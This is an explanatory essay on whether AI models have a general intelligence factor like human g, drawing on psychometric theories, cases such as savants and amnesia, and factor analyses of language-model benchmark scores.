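The psychologist Dennis Garlick suggested in 2002 that people differ in neural plasticity, the brain's ability to change its connections in response to experience. Reading and mental rotation may use separate circuits, but both sets form through learning. A person whose brain adapts more easily will develop better circuits for both, so scores on the two will correlate.

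Like Spearman's theory, Garlick's proposes a common cause, but this cause acts while a person learns a skill and not necessarily while they use it. An adult could still have well-developed circuits for many tasks after their capacity to form new ones had declined. Garlick's theory also leaves a large role for experience, since even a very adaptable brain won't learn to read without seeing any writing.

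### What the theories predict for a machine

If a machine's abilities had a strong common cause of the kind Spearman proposed, they should be fairly even, because increasing that common quantity would improve every ability that depended on it. An AI system that excels at mathematics but struggles with simple visual puzzles probably has no such quantity, or has one that matters much less than the skills specific to each task.

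Thomson's theory gives little reason to expect machines to show the correlations found in people. It holds that vocabulary and arithmetic scores correlate across people because both tests use some of the same elements of the mind. A machine may do arithmetic with elements that are useless for anything else, as a pocket calculator does. Process overlap theory also gives little reason to expect these correlations in a machine without the human executive bottleneck. But a machine could have a different bottleneck. If it loses track of long tasks, it will do badly at long tasks of every kind, however much it knows, and fixing that weakness would improve many scores at once.

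If mutualism is right, a machine's abilities should rise together if learning one skill improves others, for example if learning to program also makes it better at mathematics. They should stay uneven if engineers train each skill separately or if the skills compete for limited capacity. On Garlick's theory, a machine with a powerful learning method will have broad abilities only if its training material is broad, and will have gaps where the material is thin. Garlick's theory is probably the most natural account of language models.

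Even so, a correlation between abilities across AI models would not show which theory applies to them. Krakauer notes that it could reflect a mechanism the models share, such as their architecture. It could also arise because their training data overlap or because later models are better than earlier ones.

### Differences between people and changes within one person

The evolutionary psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa proposed that g is a mental mechanism that evolved to solve new problems, such as stopping a fire after a lightning strike or crossing a flooded river. In *Why g Is Not an Adaptation*, Borsboom and Dolan (2006) object that such a mechanism would explain how people solve these problems at all, whereas psychologists introduced g to explain the positive manifold, the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others.

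Borsboom and Dolan compare g with birth weight. Differences in birth weight may contribute to later differences in health, athletic ability and chances of survival. If nobody could weigh babies, researchers could use factor analysis to infer birth weight from these outcomes, just as they infer g from test scores. They would be right that a single variable explained the correlations, but wrong to look for a birth-weight mechanism at work inside adults. Jensen drew the same distinction when he wrote that one could in theory study intelligence in a single person, but that g "could never have been discovered with N = 1".

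A person's g score is also purely relative. *What is causal about individual differences?* (Borsboom, 2015) gives the example of John, whose g score is 1, which means that 84% of the population score lower. His score would fall to 0 if he became less intelligent, but also if he stayed the same and the population's average rose by one standard deviation. If everyone else died, John could still solve problems, but he would no longer have a position on g. Similarly, if an AI system is scored against other systems, its g score falls when better ones appear, even if the system has not changed.

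Weinberger holds that anyone who says g causes test scores must also accept that changing John's intelligence would change his scores. Borsboom replies that the claim could be about differences between people only. But he admits that he does not find this reading plausible, and that the search for "genes for intelligence" would hardly make sense under it. Weinberger's view therefore fits better with what psychologists usually want, which is for g to refer to something in each person. To support that, they need evidence about individuals as well as populations.

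Patterns between people often fail to hold within one person. Experienced typists are both faster and more accurate than beginners, so speed and accuracy correlate positively across people. But a single typist makes more mistakes when she hurries. *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches* (Molenaar, 2015) gives two conditions under which the patterns must agree, at least for normally distributed measurements. The process must be stable over time, with no trend or cycle in its average level, and the same statistical model must describe every person. A process that meets both conditions is called ergodic. Learning and development almost always break the first condition, because people improve or decline. So a factor analysis of many people on one day need not match a factor analysis of one person on many days. *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena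 in Psychological Theories* (Borsboom and Haslbeck) describes one tradition in psychology that studies how individuals function and another that studies how they differ, with results that rarely transfer between the two.

Florian Schmiedek and colleagues tested this in 2020 with data from 101 young adults, who had each done nine tasks on about 100 days over six months. The tasks measured working memory, memory for events and speed, each with words, numbers and shapes. For each person, the researchers calculated whether the nine scores rose and fell together from day to day, then compared the result with the usual correlations between people. The patterns varied from person to person and differed greatly from the pattern between people. Working memory contributed the largest share of the common variation in both cases, but the general factor was much weaker within people than between them.

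The study is good evidence that the structure of differences between people is a poor guide to how one person's performance varies, but weaker evidence against a common mechanism. In an earlier analysis of the same project, Schmiedek, Lövdén and Lindenberger found that people's performance varies systematically from day to day, but only a little. A mechanism that stays the same from day to day cannot make a person's scores rise and fall together, even if every task depends heavily on it. Brain size, for example, could contribute to differences between people without producing any correlation within any one person.

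### Clones and mice

A million clones of one person, with the same brain, education and experiences, would all be able to read, cook, argue and learn to drive. Their test scores would vary only through random error, which doesn't correlate across tests, so a psychologist who analysed the scores would find no positive manifold and no g. Yet each clone would be as general as the original person, so a mind can be general in a population where g does not exist.

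A defender of psychological g can reply that every clone still has the mechanism, and that only the evidence for it is gone. That may be true, but then the clones are general because of the mechanism rather than the factor, and finding the mechanism would require a different kind of evidence. Such populations are ordinary in software, where a company may run thousands of copies of one AI model. Comparing those copies with each other would reveal nothing about the model's range of abilities.

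In 2003, Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks, including finding their way through water, telling smells apart and learning to fear a signal. The tasks made different demands on the animals' senses, movements and motives, but mice that learned one task quickly tended to learn the others quickly too. A single factor accounted for 38% of the variance, just below the usual range for people. Krakauer cites their work as evidence for g in mice.

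The mice's general factor may partly reflect differences in stress or activity, which could affect all five tasks. But even if it reflects only learning ability, it doesn't mean that mice have anything like the range of human abilities. The share of variance that g explains depends on how similarly the members of a group rank on different tests, and they can rank similarly even if every test is well within a mouse's abilities. Pocket calculators can't read a sentence, but a group of them with chips of different speeds would have an even stronger general factor, because their speeds at addition, division and square roots would correlate almost perfectly.

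### Whether AGI research can rely on g

Serpico and Frixione distinguish AGI researchers who want a system that behaves as intelligently as a person, by whatever means, from those who want to copy the mechanisms that make people intelligent. They argue that the second group "cannot safely rely" on psychometric g, because it is a property of a population and the evidence for a general mechanism in the brain is weak. An engineer who built one general-purpose mechanism to imitate g might be imitating something the brain does not have. Serpico and Frixione recommend looking for general intelligence in the interaction of many specialised processes.

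The psychological part of this argument is strong, and the evidence from the clones and the mice supports it. The engineering advice is less convincing, because a general-purpose method might work in a machine even if the brain has nothing like it. Language models already get a wide range of skills from a single training method.

Serpico and Frixione allow that psychometric g, as measured by IQ tests, might help researchers who care only about behaviour to evaluate AI systems. But an IQ test is informative about a person because large studies have shown how people's scores relate to their other abilities. Machines' scores need the same kind of evidence before they can support the same conclusions.

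The best argument for using g is that if an AI system's abilities all depended on one mechanism, a tester could measure that mechanism with a few tasks and make a reasonable guess about the system's other abilities. Psychologists already do something similar when they predict a child's school results from g.

Human correlations alone do not justify such a guess. Suppose mathematics and visual puzzles correlate at 0.5 across people. Someone with a z-score of +1.99 in mathematics would then have an expected z-score of about +1.0 on the puzzles, and only about one such person in a hundred would score below −1.02. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the earlier example of a jagged profile, scored +1.99 in mathematics and −1.02 on the puzzles, though its mathematics score came from a comparison with experts.

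Evidence for a common mechanism would have to come from the machine itself. Researchers could change one component, such as the amount of computation the system uses for each answer, and see whether very different abilities improve together. This is much easier with software than with a brain. But the experiment would also have to test abilities that nobody considered when designing the component, because a mechanism can affect everything a system does without making the system broad.

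## How uneven human abilities can be

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but the correlations are far from perfect, so one person can be good at some tests and poor at others. These gaps are large even in healthy adults. Brain damage and developmental conditions can make them extreme, and people cite the extreme cases to argue both for and against calling uneven AI systems general.

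### Healthy adults

In 2003 the neuropsychologist David Schretlen and colleagues gave 15 tests to 197 adults without significant health problems. They turned the results into 32 z-scores per person and subtracted each person's lowest score from their highest. The gaps ranged from 1.6 to 6.1 standard deviations, and two thirds of people had a gap of more than 3. On an IQ test, 3 standard deviations is the difference between scores of 80 and 125.

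Comparing the two most extreme scores out of 32 exaggerates the unevenness, because a lucky guess or a lapse of attention can produce either one. But when Schretlen and colleagues removed everyone's highest and lowest scores, 27% still had a gap of more than 3. The gap can also be large within one kind of ability. *Intraindividual Variability in Executive Function Performance in Healthy Adults* (Buczylowska and Petermann, 2018) found gaps of 0.47 to 5.20 in the scores of 444 people on six tests of planning, judgment and similar skills.

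Someone with a large gap may still be above average at everything. Psychologists therefore also count how often healthy people get scores that would look abnormal in a clinic. Laurence Binder, Grant Iverson and Brian Brooks reviewed such counts in *To Err Is Human* (2009) and concluded that it is normal for healthy people to have some abnormal scores. For example, Robert Heaton and colleagues (2004) tested 1,189 neurologically normal adults on at least 25 measures. Of these, 87% had at least one score more than one standard deviation below average, and 28% had at least one score more than two below.

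Tanner-Eggen, Balzer and colleagues (2015) give a fuller count for Switzerland in *The Neuropsychological Assessment of Cognitive Deficits Considering Measures of Performance Variability*. They interviewed volunteers to exclude anyone with a relevant illness, and took 20 scores from 13 tests of memory, attention, executive functions and spatial ability. The table covers the 530 people aged 20 or over.

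| A low score is one below the | People with at least one | People with at least three |
|---|---|---|
| 16th percentile | 73.0% | 40.9% |
| 7th percentile | 46.2% | 14.9% |
| 2nd percentile | 17.2% | 2.3% |

Binder and colleagues call a number of low scores uncommon if fewer than 20% of healthy people have that many. By this rule, a Swiss adult's number of scores below the 16th percentile is uncommon only if it reaches six out of 20. Low scores are common in children too. *Cognitive weaknesses or impairments on the NIH toolbox cognition battery in children and adolescents* reports that half of a large American sample scored at or below the 16th percentile on at least one of only five tests.

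Tanner-Eggen and colleagues also calculated the standard deviation of each person's own z-scores. It was typically about 0.75, and only 8% of people reached 1. They describe this spread as relatively small. The apparent conflict with Schretlen comes mostly from the measure, since Schretlen used the gap between each person's highest and lowest scores. The highest and lowest of 32 scores from a bell curve are usually about 4.1 standard deviations apart, so a standard deviation of 0.75 implies a gap of about 3.1, close to what Schretlen found.

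Morris and colleagues (2026) also used the standard deviation of a profile to measure jaggedness in AI models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a standard deviation of 1.50, higher than anyone in the Swiss sample, where the maximum was about 1.28. Gemini 3 Pro's 0.91 would put it among the most uneven sixth of that sample. These comparisons are very rough, because the models' figures come from two tests, one of them scored against experts. But they suggest that a model can be more jagged than healthy people and its successor can fall within their range a few months later.

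Most healthy people also lack a single ability that stands far above the rest. *Within-Person Test Score Distributions* examined how each of 327 adults' scores were distributed across 30 measures. Nobody's scores were abnormally lopsided, and at most 4.9% of people had an unusual number of extreme scores. A typical person's scores spread fairly smoothly around their own average. The tests did not cover skills such as piano or chess, so they could have missed a remarkable talent.

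People can have large gaps between their abilities and still get into university. *What Lies Behind Diagnostic Labels?*, a study of university students with learning disorders, found differences of up to 50 IQ points, or more than three standard deviations, between a student's scores for different broad abilities. Each score combines several tests, so chance is a less likely explanation for these gaps than for Schretlen's extremes.

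A low score in a healthy person rarely means that an ability is missing. Suppose people recall an average of 11 words from a list of 15, with a standard deviation of 2.5. Someone two standard deviations below average still recalls six words, and has only a minor inconvenience when shopping without a list. Someone with severe amnesia may recall none after a short delay.

### Savants

A savant is a person with a developmental disability, or sometimes a brain injury, who has a skill far above their other abilities. In *Savant Syndrome*, the psychiatrist Darold Treffert (2013) lists five usual areas for these skills: music, art, mathematics, mechanical or spatial skills, and calendar calculation (naming the day of the week for any date). Most savants have an IQ between 50 and 70, but some score 125 or higher. Treffert uses the term "prodigious savant" only for the very few whose skill would be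 astonishing even in someone without a disability.

Leslie Lemke, a blind American pianist and savant, had a verbal IQ of 58, and a neuropsychologist who gave him several other tests placed him between 35 and 55. At 14 he played Tchaikovsky's first piano concerto after hearing it once on television, apparently without a mistake. That story comes from Treffert, who has known Lemke for years, but researchers have also tested Lemke's playing. In 1989 Beate Hermelin and colleagues, including Treffert, asked Lemke and a professional musician to improvise on pieces by Grieg and Bartók. The researchers judged that the two differed more in taste and personality than in musicianship.

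An earlier experiment by Hermelin's group compared five musical savants, whose average IQ was 59, with six children who had studied music for two years. The savants did better on tests of musical inventiveness, and on timing, balance and complexity. This is good evidence that savants do more than copy, but not that they have more musical talent than other people, because they may have practised far longer than the children.

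Savants can use their skill flexibly within its own area. *In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language Is Triggered by Structured Information* describes calendar calculators who can also work backward from a weekday, for example by listing the years in which March begins on a Friday. Savants seem to rarely transfer their skill to other areas. Treffert's *The savant syndrome* (2009) links every savant skill to a massive memory, but according to *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences between savant and non-savant children with autism*, that memory is usually limited to the area of expertise.

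A savant's exceptional skill may not be completely isolated from their other abilities, though. In *Defining the clinical and cognitive phenotype of child savants with autism spectrum disorder* (2017), autistic children with savant skills had better working memory and analytic skills than autistic children without them. In *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* (2018), Hughes, Ward and colleagues compared 44 autistic adults with savant skills, 36 without, and 31 adults with neither autism nor a savant skill. The savants reported more obsessional behaviour and a stronger drive to look for rules and patterns, and they approached the unfamiliar task of calendar calculation differently. But participants judged for themselves whether they had a savant skill, and the autistic participants were all high-functioning, so the results may not apply to someone like Lemke.

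Treffert believes that training a savant's talent also improves language, social skills and daily living. He bases this on long clinical experience, without a comparison group, so it's hard to tell whether the training helped or attentive families and teachers did. By contrast, Nadia, a British girl who drew with extraordinary realism as a small child, learned to speak in sentences of two or three words after intensive help at school, but gradually lost her skill at drawing. In middle age she lived in a care home, totally dependent on the staff. Treffert regards her loss of skill as an exception.

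The savant most like a language model is probably Christopher, whom the linguists Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli described in *The Mind of a Savant* (1995). Christopher could read, write and translate 15 to 20 languages. He scored 89 to 102 on verbal intelligence tests but only 42 to 76 on non-verbal ones. He lived in sheltered accommodation because he could not look after himself, and he had trouble finding his way around.

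Smith and Tsimpli tested the limits of Christopher's talent by teaching him Epun, a language they had invented with both natural rules, which resemble those of real languages, and unnatural rules, which occur in none. Christopher did well with the natural rules. Neither he nor a comparison group of students worked out an unnatural rule that involved counting the words in a sentence. The students worked out other unnatural rules that changed the order of words, but Christopher did not. His talent was therefore for human languages, not for rules in general. When Smith and colleagues later taught him British Sign Language, he learned much of it but struggled with signs that use positions in space to show where things are.

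### Amnesia with a normal IQ

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old with severe epilepsy who became known in research papers as H.M. The operation reduced his seizures but left him almost unable to form new lasting memories. When the psychologist Brenda Milner tested him in 1955, his IQ was 112, slightly higher than before the operation, but he scored 67 on a memory scale with an average of 100.

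H.M. could hold a conversation, repeat a short list of numbers, solve crosswords and learn a new physical skill. Over three days, Milner had him trace a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror, and he improved steadily although he did not remember having done it before. But he read the same magazines again and again, and half an hour after lunch he could not name anything he had eaten. He lived with his parents, then with a relative, and finally in a nursing home.

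H.M.'s reasoning could not make up for his memory loss, because he had to remember a problem to reason about it later. He could still get a high IQ score because the test barely measured the ability he had lost. Each question in an intelligence test takes only seconds or minutes, and many draw on knowledge he had acquired before the operation.

H.M. had a normal memory until he was 27, so his case can't show whether a person could become intelligent without one. Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues (1997) studied three young people with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain essential for remembering events. One had suffered the damage at birth, one by the age of four and one at nine. All three had attended ordinary schools, and their speech, reading and factual knowledge were low average to average, even though they forgot the events of their own lives almost as soon as they happened.

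The three could not reliably find their way in familiar places, keep appointments or describe what they had done that day. According to their parents, none of them could safely be left alone. They had learned many facts without remembering the lessons, which suggests that memory for facts and memory for events are at least partly separate. Despite their good factual knowledge, they lacked the independence that most people their age have.

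### Williams syndrome

Williams syndrome results from the loss of about 25 genes on one copy of chromosome 7. People with the syndrome usually have a mild to moderate intellectual disability, but they tend to be sociable and talkative, and their language is much better than their ability to draw or assemble patterns. The neuroscientist Ursula Bellugi described an 18-year-old with an IQ of 49 who gave a lively spoken account of an elephant but drew one as a set of scattered parts.

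Early accounts of Williams syndrome sometimes described language as intact, but later studies have shown that it is only a relative strength. In 2010 Carolyn Mervis and Angela John reported that 120 children with the syndrome had average scores in the 70s for language and reasoning and in the 50s for spatial ability. Vocabulary is stronger than grammar or the use of language in conversation. Even a normal score can be misleading. Annette Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues found that people with the syndrome could match others on a standard face-recognition test while relying more on single features and less on the arrangement of the face.

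Many adults with the syndrome approach strangers easily but find it hard to keep friends, and their trust makes them easy to exploit. When Patricia Howlin and colleagues studied 62 adults with the syndrome in 1998, the average IQ was 61, and most lived with their parents or in supported housing. Fluent speech can hide how much help a person needs, because listeners assume that someone who talks well also understands well.

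### Is a jagged AI system like a savant?

A sceptic about AGI may argue that Lemke could play a concerto but not live alone, so a machine that proves theorems but makes elementary mistakes is no more general than he was. The sceptic is right that one exceptional ability is poor evidence of other abilities. Anyone who judged from Christopher's translations whether he could find his way across a town would have been wrong.

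The label "savant" is much less convincing as a description of the best AI systems. A savant with a low IQ does badly on most mental tests but excels at one thing, often something the tests leave out. GPT-6.2 Astra does well on a wide range of tests but has a few conspicuous weaknesses, such as guessing. That profile is closer to H.M.'s than to Lemke's. We also can't infer much about a person's other abilities from the label, since some savants have an above-average IQ and some of those in the study by Hughes and colleagues may manage perfectly well on their own.

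Comparing AI systems with people like Lemke can also make the systems look more capable than they are. Over many years, Lemke moved from copying music to improvising and then to composing, so he kept learning from his own experience. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing long-term memories. A system with that limitation lacks an ability that Lemke had, even if it scores much higher on an IQ test.

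### Do severe deficits in people excuse those of machines?

H.M.'s case can also be used to argue the opposite. Most people would call him intelligent, and few would say that the operation left him with a mind as narrow as a chess program's. If a person can lack a major ability and still have general intelligence, it seems unfair to require a machine to have every ability.

This argument refutes the view that general intelligence requires an even profile, or that one missing ability reduces a mind to a narrow one. Developmental amnesia strengthens the argument, because the patient who had brain damage from birth acquired broad knowledge without ever having a normal memory for events. But it does not show that a machine with a similar deficit is an AGI. Calling H.M. "generally intelligent" describes his reasoning and his IQ, whereas definitions of AGI set a standard for what a system can do,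 and he would not have met them either. He could not have scored 100% on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, which includes long-term memory. He also could not have done most economically valuable work, as OpenAI's charter requires, and as an adult he did simple, repetitive jobs at a sheltered workshop.

There are also reasons, mostly unrelated to their scores, to describe people generously. Nobody has to pass a test to count as a full member of society, and calling a disabled person less than generally intelligent would be cruel and uninformative. A company that wants to announce an AGI isn't owed the same generosity.

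The people in these cases look more capable than they would be alone because others support them. Nadia's carers, H.M.'s relatives and the parents of the children with amnesia did the remembering and planning that those in their care could not do. AI systems also get help from users who correct them and engineers who give them notes and search tools. A fair comparison allows both sides the same help, so if a model may keep notes between sessions, the person should have a notebook. If a human supervisor chooses the model's tasks and catches its mistakes, the supervisor's judgment is not part of the model's ability.

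H.M.'s family could compensate for his amnesia because their own memories were normal. Copies of one AI model all have the same deficits, so they can't compensate for each other in the same way, although a different model or a person might. A deficit that a society can easily tolerate in one member could therefore be a serious problem in a system that is supposed to replace most of its members.

Both arguments also rely on cases that are famous because they are unusual. Scoville and Milner described ten patients in 1957, most of whom had a severe mental illness that made their memory harder to assess. H.M. became the standard example because his deficit was so clear. Vargha-Khadem and colleagues likewise studied children whose intelligence had survived, but many children with early brain damage have impaired intelligence. Such cases prove that one ability can be lost while another is preserved,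 but they don't show how often this happens.

The frequency of savant skills among autistic people is uncertain. Treffert estimates about one in ten, while one study that Hughes and colleagues cite puts it as high as 37%. *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism* (Meilleur, Jelenic and Mottron, 2014) points out that the reported rates depend on the criteria for a talent. Reports about AI have a similar bias, because people share a model's most brilliant proofs and silliest mistakes, and seldom its ordinary answers.

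The samples of healthy adults are a better guide to how much unevenness a standard for AGI should tolerate, because nobody chose those people for their unusual profiles. Nearly three quarters of healthy Swiss adults would fail a test of AGI that required a score above the 16th percentile on each of 20 measures. But a test that ignored a complete inability to form new memories would pass a system with the deficit that left H.M. dependent on others for the rest of his life.

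## Whether AI systems share a general factor

AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and this pattern is stronger than it is in people. Researchers have shown this by applying factor analysis to models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for AI, just as psychologists apply it to people's scores on mental tests.

A group of AI models is an odd population, though. Companies design each new model to beat the last one and know which benchmarks customers will look at. Many models are slightly modified copies of others, and the largest can be more than a hundred times the size of the smallest. Any of these could produce correlations not found in people.

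### From three factors to one

In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models from 2021 to 2023. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reports that the average correlation between two tasks was 0.56 and that the analysis produced three factors: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting text). Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, so a second analysis, of the factors themselves, might have found a general factor above all three. The three-factor model fitted the data poorly, which Burnell and colleagues expected with so few language models.

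Studies with larger samples soon found a simpler structure. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) analyzed 1,232 models from a public leaderboard and found that one factor explained 85% of the variance in their scores. One factor also explained 85% of the variance in a separate set of 88 models and ten language tests. Ilić then repeatedly drew two random sets of ten tests and extracted a general factor from each, and the two factors correlated at 0.99 on average. General factors from different test batteries agree similarly in people, but the agreement between models' factors is less impressive because nearly all the tests came from one collection of multiple-choice exams.

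Ilić's sample also included many near-identical models. A year later, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed those that were too similar, leaving 591. They chose 12 tests to represent four broad abilities from CHC theory: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. The general factor explained about 66% of the variance. The four abilities did not appear as separate factors, and the only other factor was a smaller one that combined reading with knowledge.

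The average correlation between the 12 tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for typical tests in people. Part of the difference comes from the tests. Half of them had about 300 questions or more, far more than a person could answer without tiring, and scores on longer tests contain less random error. But the six shortest tests, with about 50 questions or fewer, still had an average correlation of 0.63. The tests also covered a narrow range of abilities, leaving out spatial ability, short-term memory and speed. In people, verbal tests correlate with each other at 0.55 to 0.60, so narrowness probably explains some of the gap but not all.

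More recent benchmarks give a similar result. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, including graduate-level science, competition mathematics, programming, following instructions and using a computer's command line. One factor explained 75% of the variance. The loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, to 0.94 for the science benchmark. This is stronger evidence for a general factor than the early studies, because the tasks have less in common. However, none of the ten mainly tests vision.

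### Epoch AI's single scale

If one factor explains most of the differences between models, a single number can summarise each model fairly well. Epoch AI has built such a scale. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α. They then look for the values that best fit the known scores, using an S-shaped curve:

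expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α is 1, a model two points higher should score 88%, and a model two points lower should score 12%. The scale lets researchers compare an old model with a new one even if the two never took the same test, as long as results from other models link their tests. This is useful because models often reach nearly full marks on a benchmark within a year or two, and researchers then stop using it.

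The formula assumes that capability has one dimension, so the scale cannot be evidence for a general factor. The factor analyses make that assumption reasonable. "Difficulty" here means difficulty for AI models. If every model fails a task that a child finds easy, that task is rated as highly difficult, just as a research problem in mathematics would be.

### Did the factor weaken in 2024?

Krakauer examined whether the general factor changes as AI develops, using scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025. More than half of the scores were missing, and only 19 models had results on all five of the main benchmarks: exam questions in many subjects, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Across those 19 models, the first principal component explained 90% of the variance, which is very high even for a method that tends to produce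 high percentages when there are few tests.

Krakauer then left out the science benchmark and analysed four periods separately.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

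In Krakauer's account, the general factor was strongest when every company improved its models in the same way, by making them larger and training them on more data. Companies then began to specialise. From September 2024 they released reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Extra reasoning helps more with competition mathematics than with recalling facts, so a second dimension could have appeared.

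The 64% figure is far too uncertain to support this account, because it comes from only four models. Krakauer checked the other results by shuffling each benchmark's scores among the models, which destroys any real correlation. With seven models and four benchmarks, about one shuffle in twenty still gave a first component of 64% or more. With only four models, chance can produce an even larger one. The last row of the table is therefore compatible with two factors, one factor, or no correlation. Krakauer accepts that the data cannot confirm a second factor, and none of the larger samples passed the test for one either.

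The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, is based on eight models in the first period and seven in the second. With the science benchmark included, the share fell from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. Krakauer attributes the fall to real differences between the newer designs. A more mundane explanation is that the tests had become too easy. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and leading models were approaching full marks on the simpler benchmarks. Scores bunched near the maximum correlate weakly, as in some studies of very able people. When Krakauer added the models one at a time instead of dividing them into periods, the first component of the four benchmarks never explained less than 90% of the variance. The 75% that Haznitrama and colleagues later found, with many more models, also makes a collapse of the general factor unlikely.

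Krakauer also subtracted the general component from every score and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer takes this as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another, but the subtraction alone would produce an average of about −0.25. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the general component, so the remainders of a model's five scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model with a positive remainder on one benchmark must have a negative remainder on others.

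The positive correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics and science still correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and programming at 0.53. These pairs may reflect smaller factors below the general factor, one for hard reasoning and one for routine step-by-step work, much like the broad abilities in people.

### Are newer models simply better at everything?

A sample of models from 2019 and 2025 will show a general factor if every ability has improved over time, even if nothing connects the abilities within a model. In Krakauer's data, release date alone accounts for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark.

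To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance from the line. A model then gets a positive score in mathematics only if it did better than expected for its date. All ten correlations between the five benchmarks remained positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component still explained 77% of the variance. Progress over time therefore explains only part of the factor.

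However, a company may release a large, expensive model and a small, cheap one on the same day, and the small one will probably fall below the line on every benchmark. Differences in size could therefore explain part of the remaining 77%.

### Does the factor stand in for size?

Kearns argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for a language model's size. Size is usually measured as the number of parameters, the values a model learns during training. The evidence comes from 4,395 models and 19 tasks, which included tracking objects as people swap them, parsing logical formulas and recognising sarcasm. The largest factor explained 72% of the common variance. Size, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 47% of the differences between models on this factor. When the analysis took size into account, no single factor dominated, and the largest two explained 41% and 36% of the common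 variance.

This is weaker evidence that the general factor is an illusion than it looks, because Kearns made two changes at once. The second version also converted the scores to allow for their S-shaped rise with size. When Kearns converted the scores but left size out, the factors split in almost the same way, into 41%, 37% and 14%. So the conversion, rather than size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

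Two of Kearns's other results suggest that the factor is more than size. Taking size into account reduced the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48, about the usual level in people. Kearns also predicted how the top fifth of models on a task would score on it, with an average squared error of 3.56 when using size alone and 1.47 when using the principal components of the other 18 tasks. Scores on the other tasks evidently contain a lot of information about a model that its size does not.

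The earlier studies also found that larger models tend to score higher on the general factor, but that size explains only part of the variation. Ilić reported a correlation of 0.48 between size and the general factor. Ilić and Gignac estimated that size explained about a quarter of the variance in their general factor, with the largest gains among models of up to ten billion parameters. Two models of the same size can differ greatly because of their training.

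The factor would still be real even if size explained all of it. Size could be the common cause that makes some models better at everything, just as some psychologists have proposed brain size as a cause of g. Some experimental evidence for this comes from a 2023 study of Google's PaLM 2, cited by Ilić and Gignac, in which researchers tested versions with about 4, 7, 10 and 16 billion parameters on 27 benchmarks. Performance rose with size, though not at the same rate on every test. This is better evidence of a cause than a correlation across models from different companies, because those models differ in many ways besides size.

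### Shared data and shared mechanisms

Krakauer suggests that models' scores may correlate because companies train them on overlapping collections of internet text. Overlap alone cannot produce the correlation, because models that learned exactly the same things would have no differences to correlate. The explanation works if some models learn from more of the text, or from better selections of it. The internet covers law, medicine and history, so a model that learns more from it will probably do better at all three.

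Training data may also explain why the reading and knowledge tests are so closely related. Ilić and Gignac's three composites of knowledge tests correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, even though they covered subjects as different as ethics and health. People's knowledge of different subjects depends on their schooling and interests, and few people study every subject, but a language model's training data can cover them all. Ilić and Gignac could not test this explanation directly because they did not have details of the training data for enough models.

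Nearly all of these models also share a basic design, the transformer, and learn by predicting text. This shared design can explain why an improvement in one model spreads to many tasks at once. If a larger transformer predicts every kind of text better, differences in size between models could contribute to the general factor. Like shared data, though, a shared design can't explain why one model outperforms another.

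Company budgets could also make benchmark scores correlate, without any general improvement in the models. A rich company can pay for separate work on mathematics, programming and science, and its models will do better on all three benchmarks than a poor company's models. The correlations alone don't show which explanation is right. The PaLM 2 experiment supports a general improvement, at least for size, because size was the one main ingredient that changed and many scores rose.

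### Intelligence or achievement?

Ilić called the factor in language models "general intelligence". Ilić and Gignac called it "artificial general ability" because they were unsure whether the tests measured intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, define intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve a new goal. Achievement is what someone has learned to do through instruction or practice, and expertise is achievement at an exceptionally high level. A law student who passes the bar exam after months of study has shown achievement. To measure intelligence, a test needs kinds of problems the student has not practised.

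Skill at a practised task may be poor evidence of other abilities. A typical adult can repeat about seven digits, and one student could repeat 82 after about 250 hours of practice. But researchers found that training people to remember digits did not even improve their memory for letters. Gignac and Szodorai argue that AI systems often train on the content of the tests used to measure them, so their high scores are better evidence of achievement than of intelligence.

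A general factor in benchmark scores does not show whether AI models solve new problems or recall old ones, because scores on achievement tests also correlate with each other. English children's exam results, for example, have a strong general factor even though every child has studied for the exams.

Better evidence comes from problems that are certainly new. Kearns cites studies in which rewording a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, drastically changed models' scores. This suggests that some of the models had learned the questions rather than the skill. But since Gignac and Szodorai reached their conclusion in early 2024, AI systems have proved mathematical results that had been open for decades, so nobody could have trained them on the answers. The best systems now show intelligence in Gignac and Szodorai's sense, at least in mathematics, but their other abilities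 need separate evidence.

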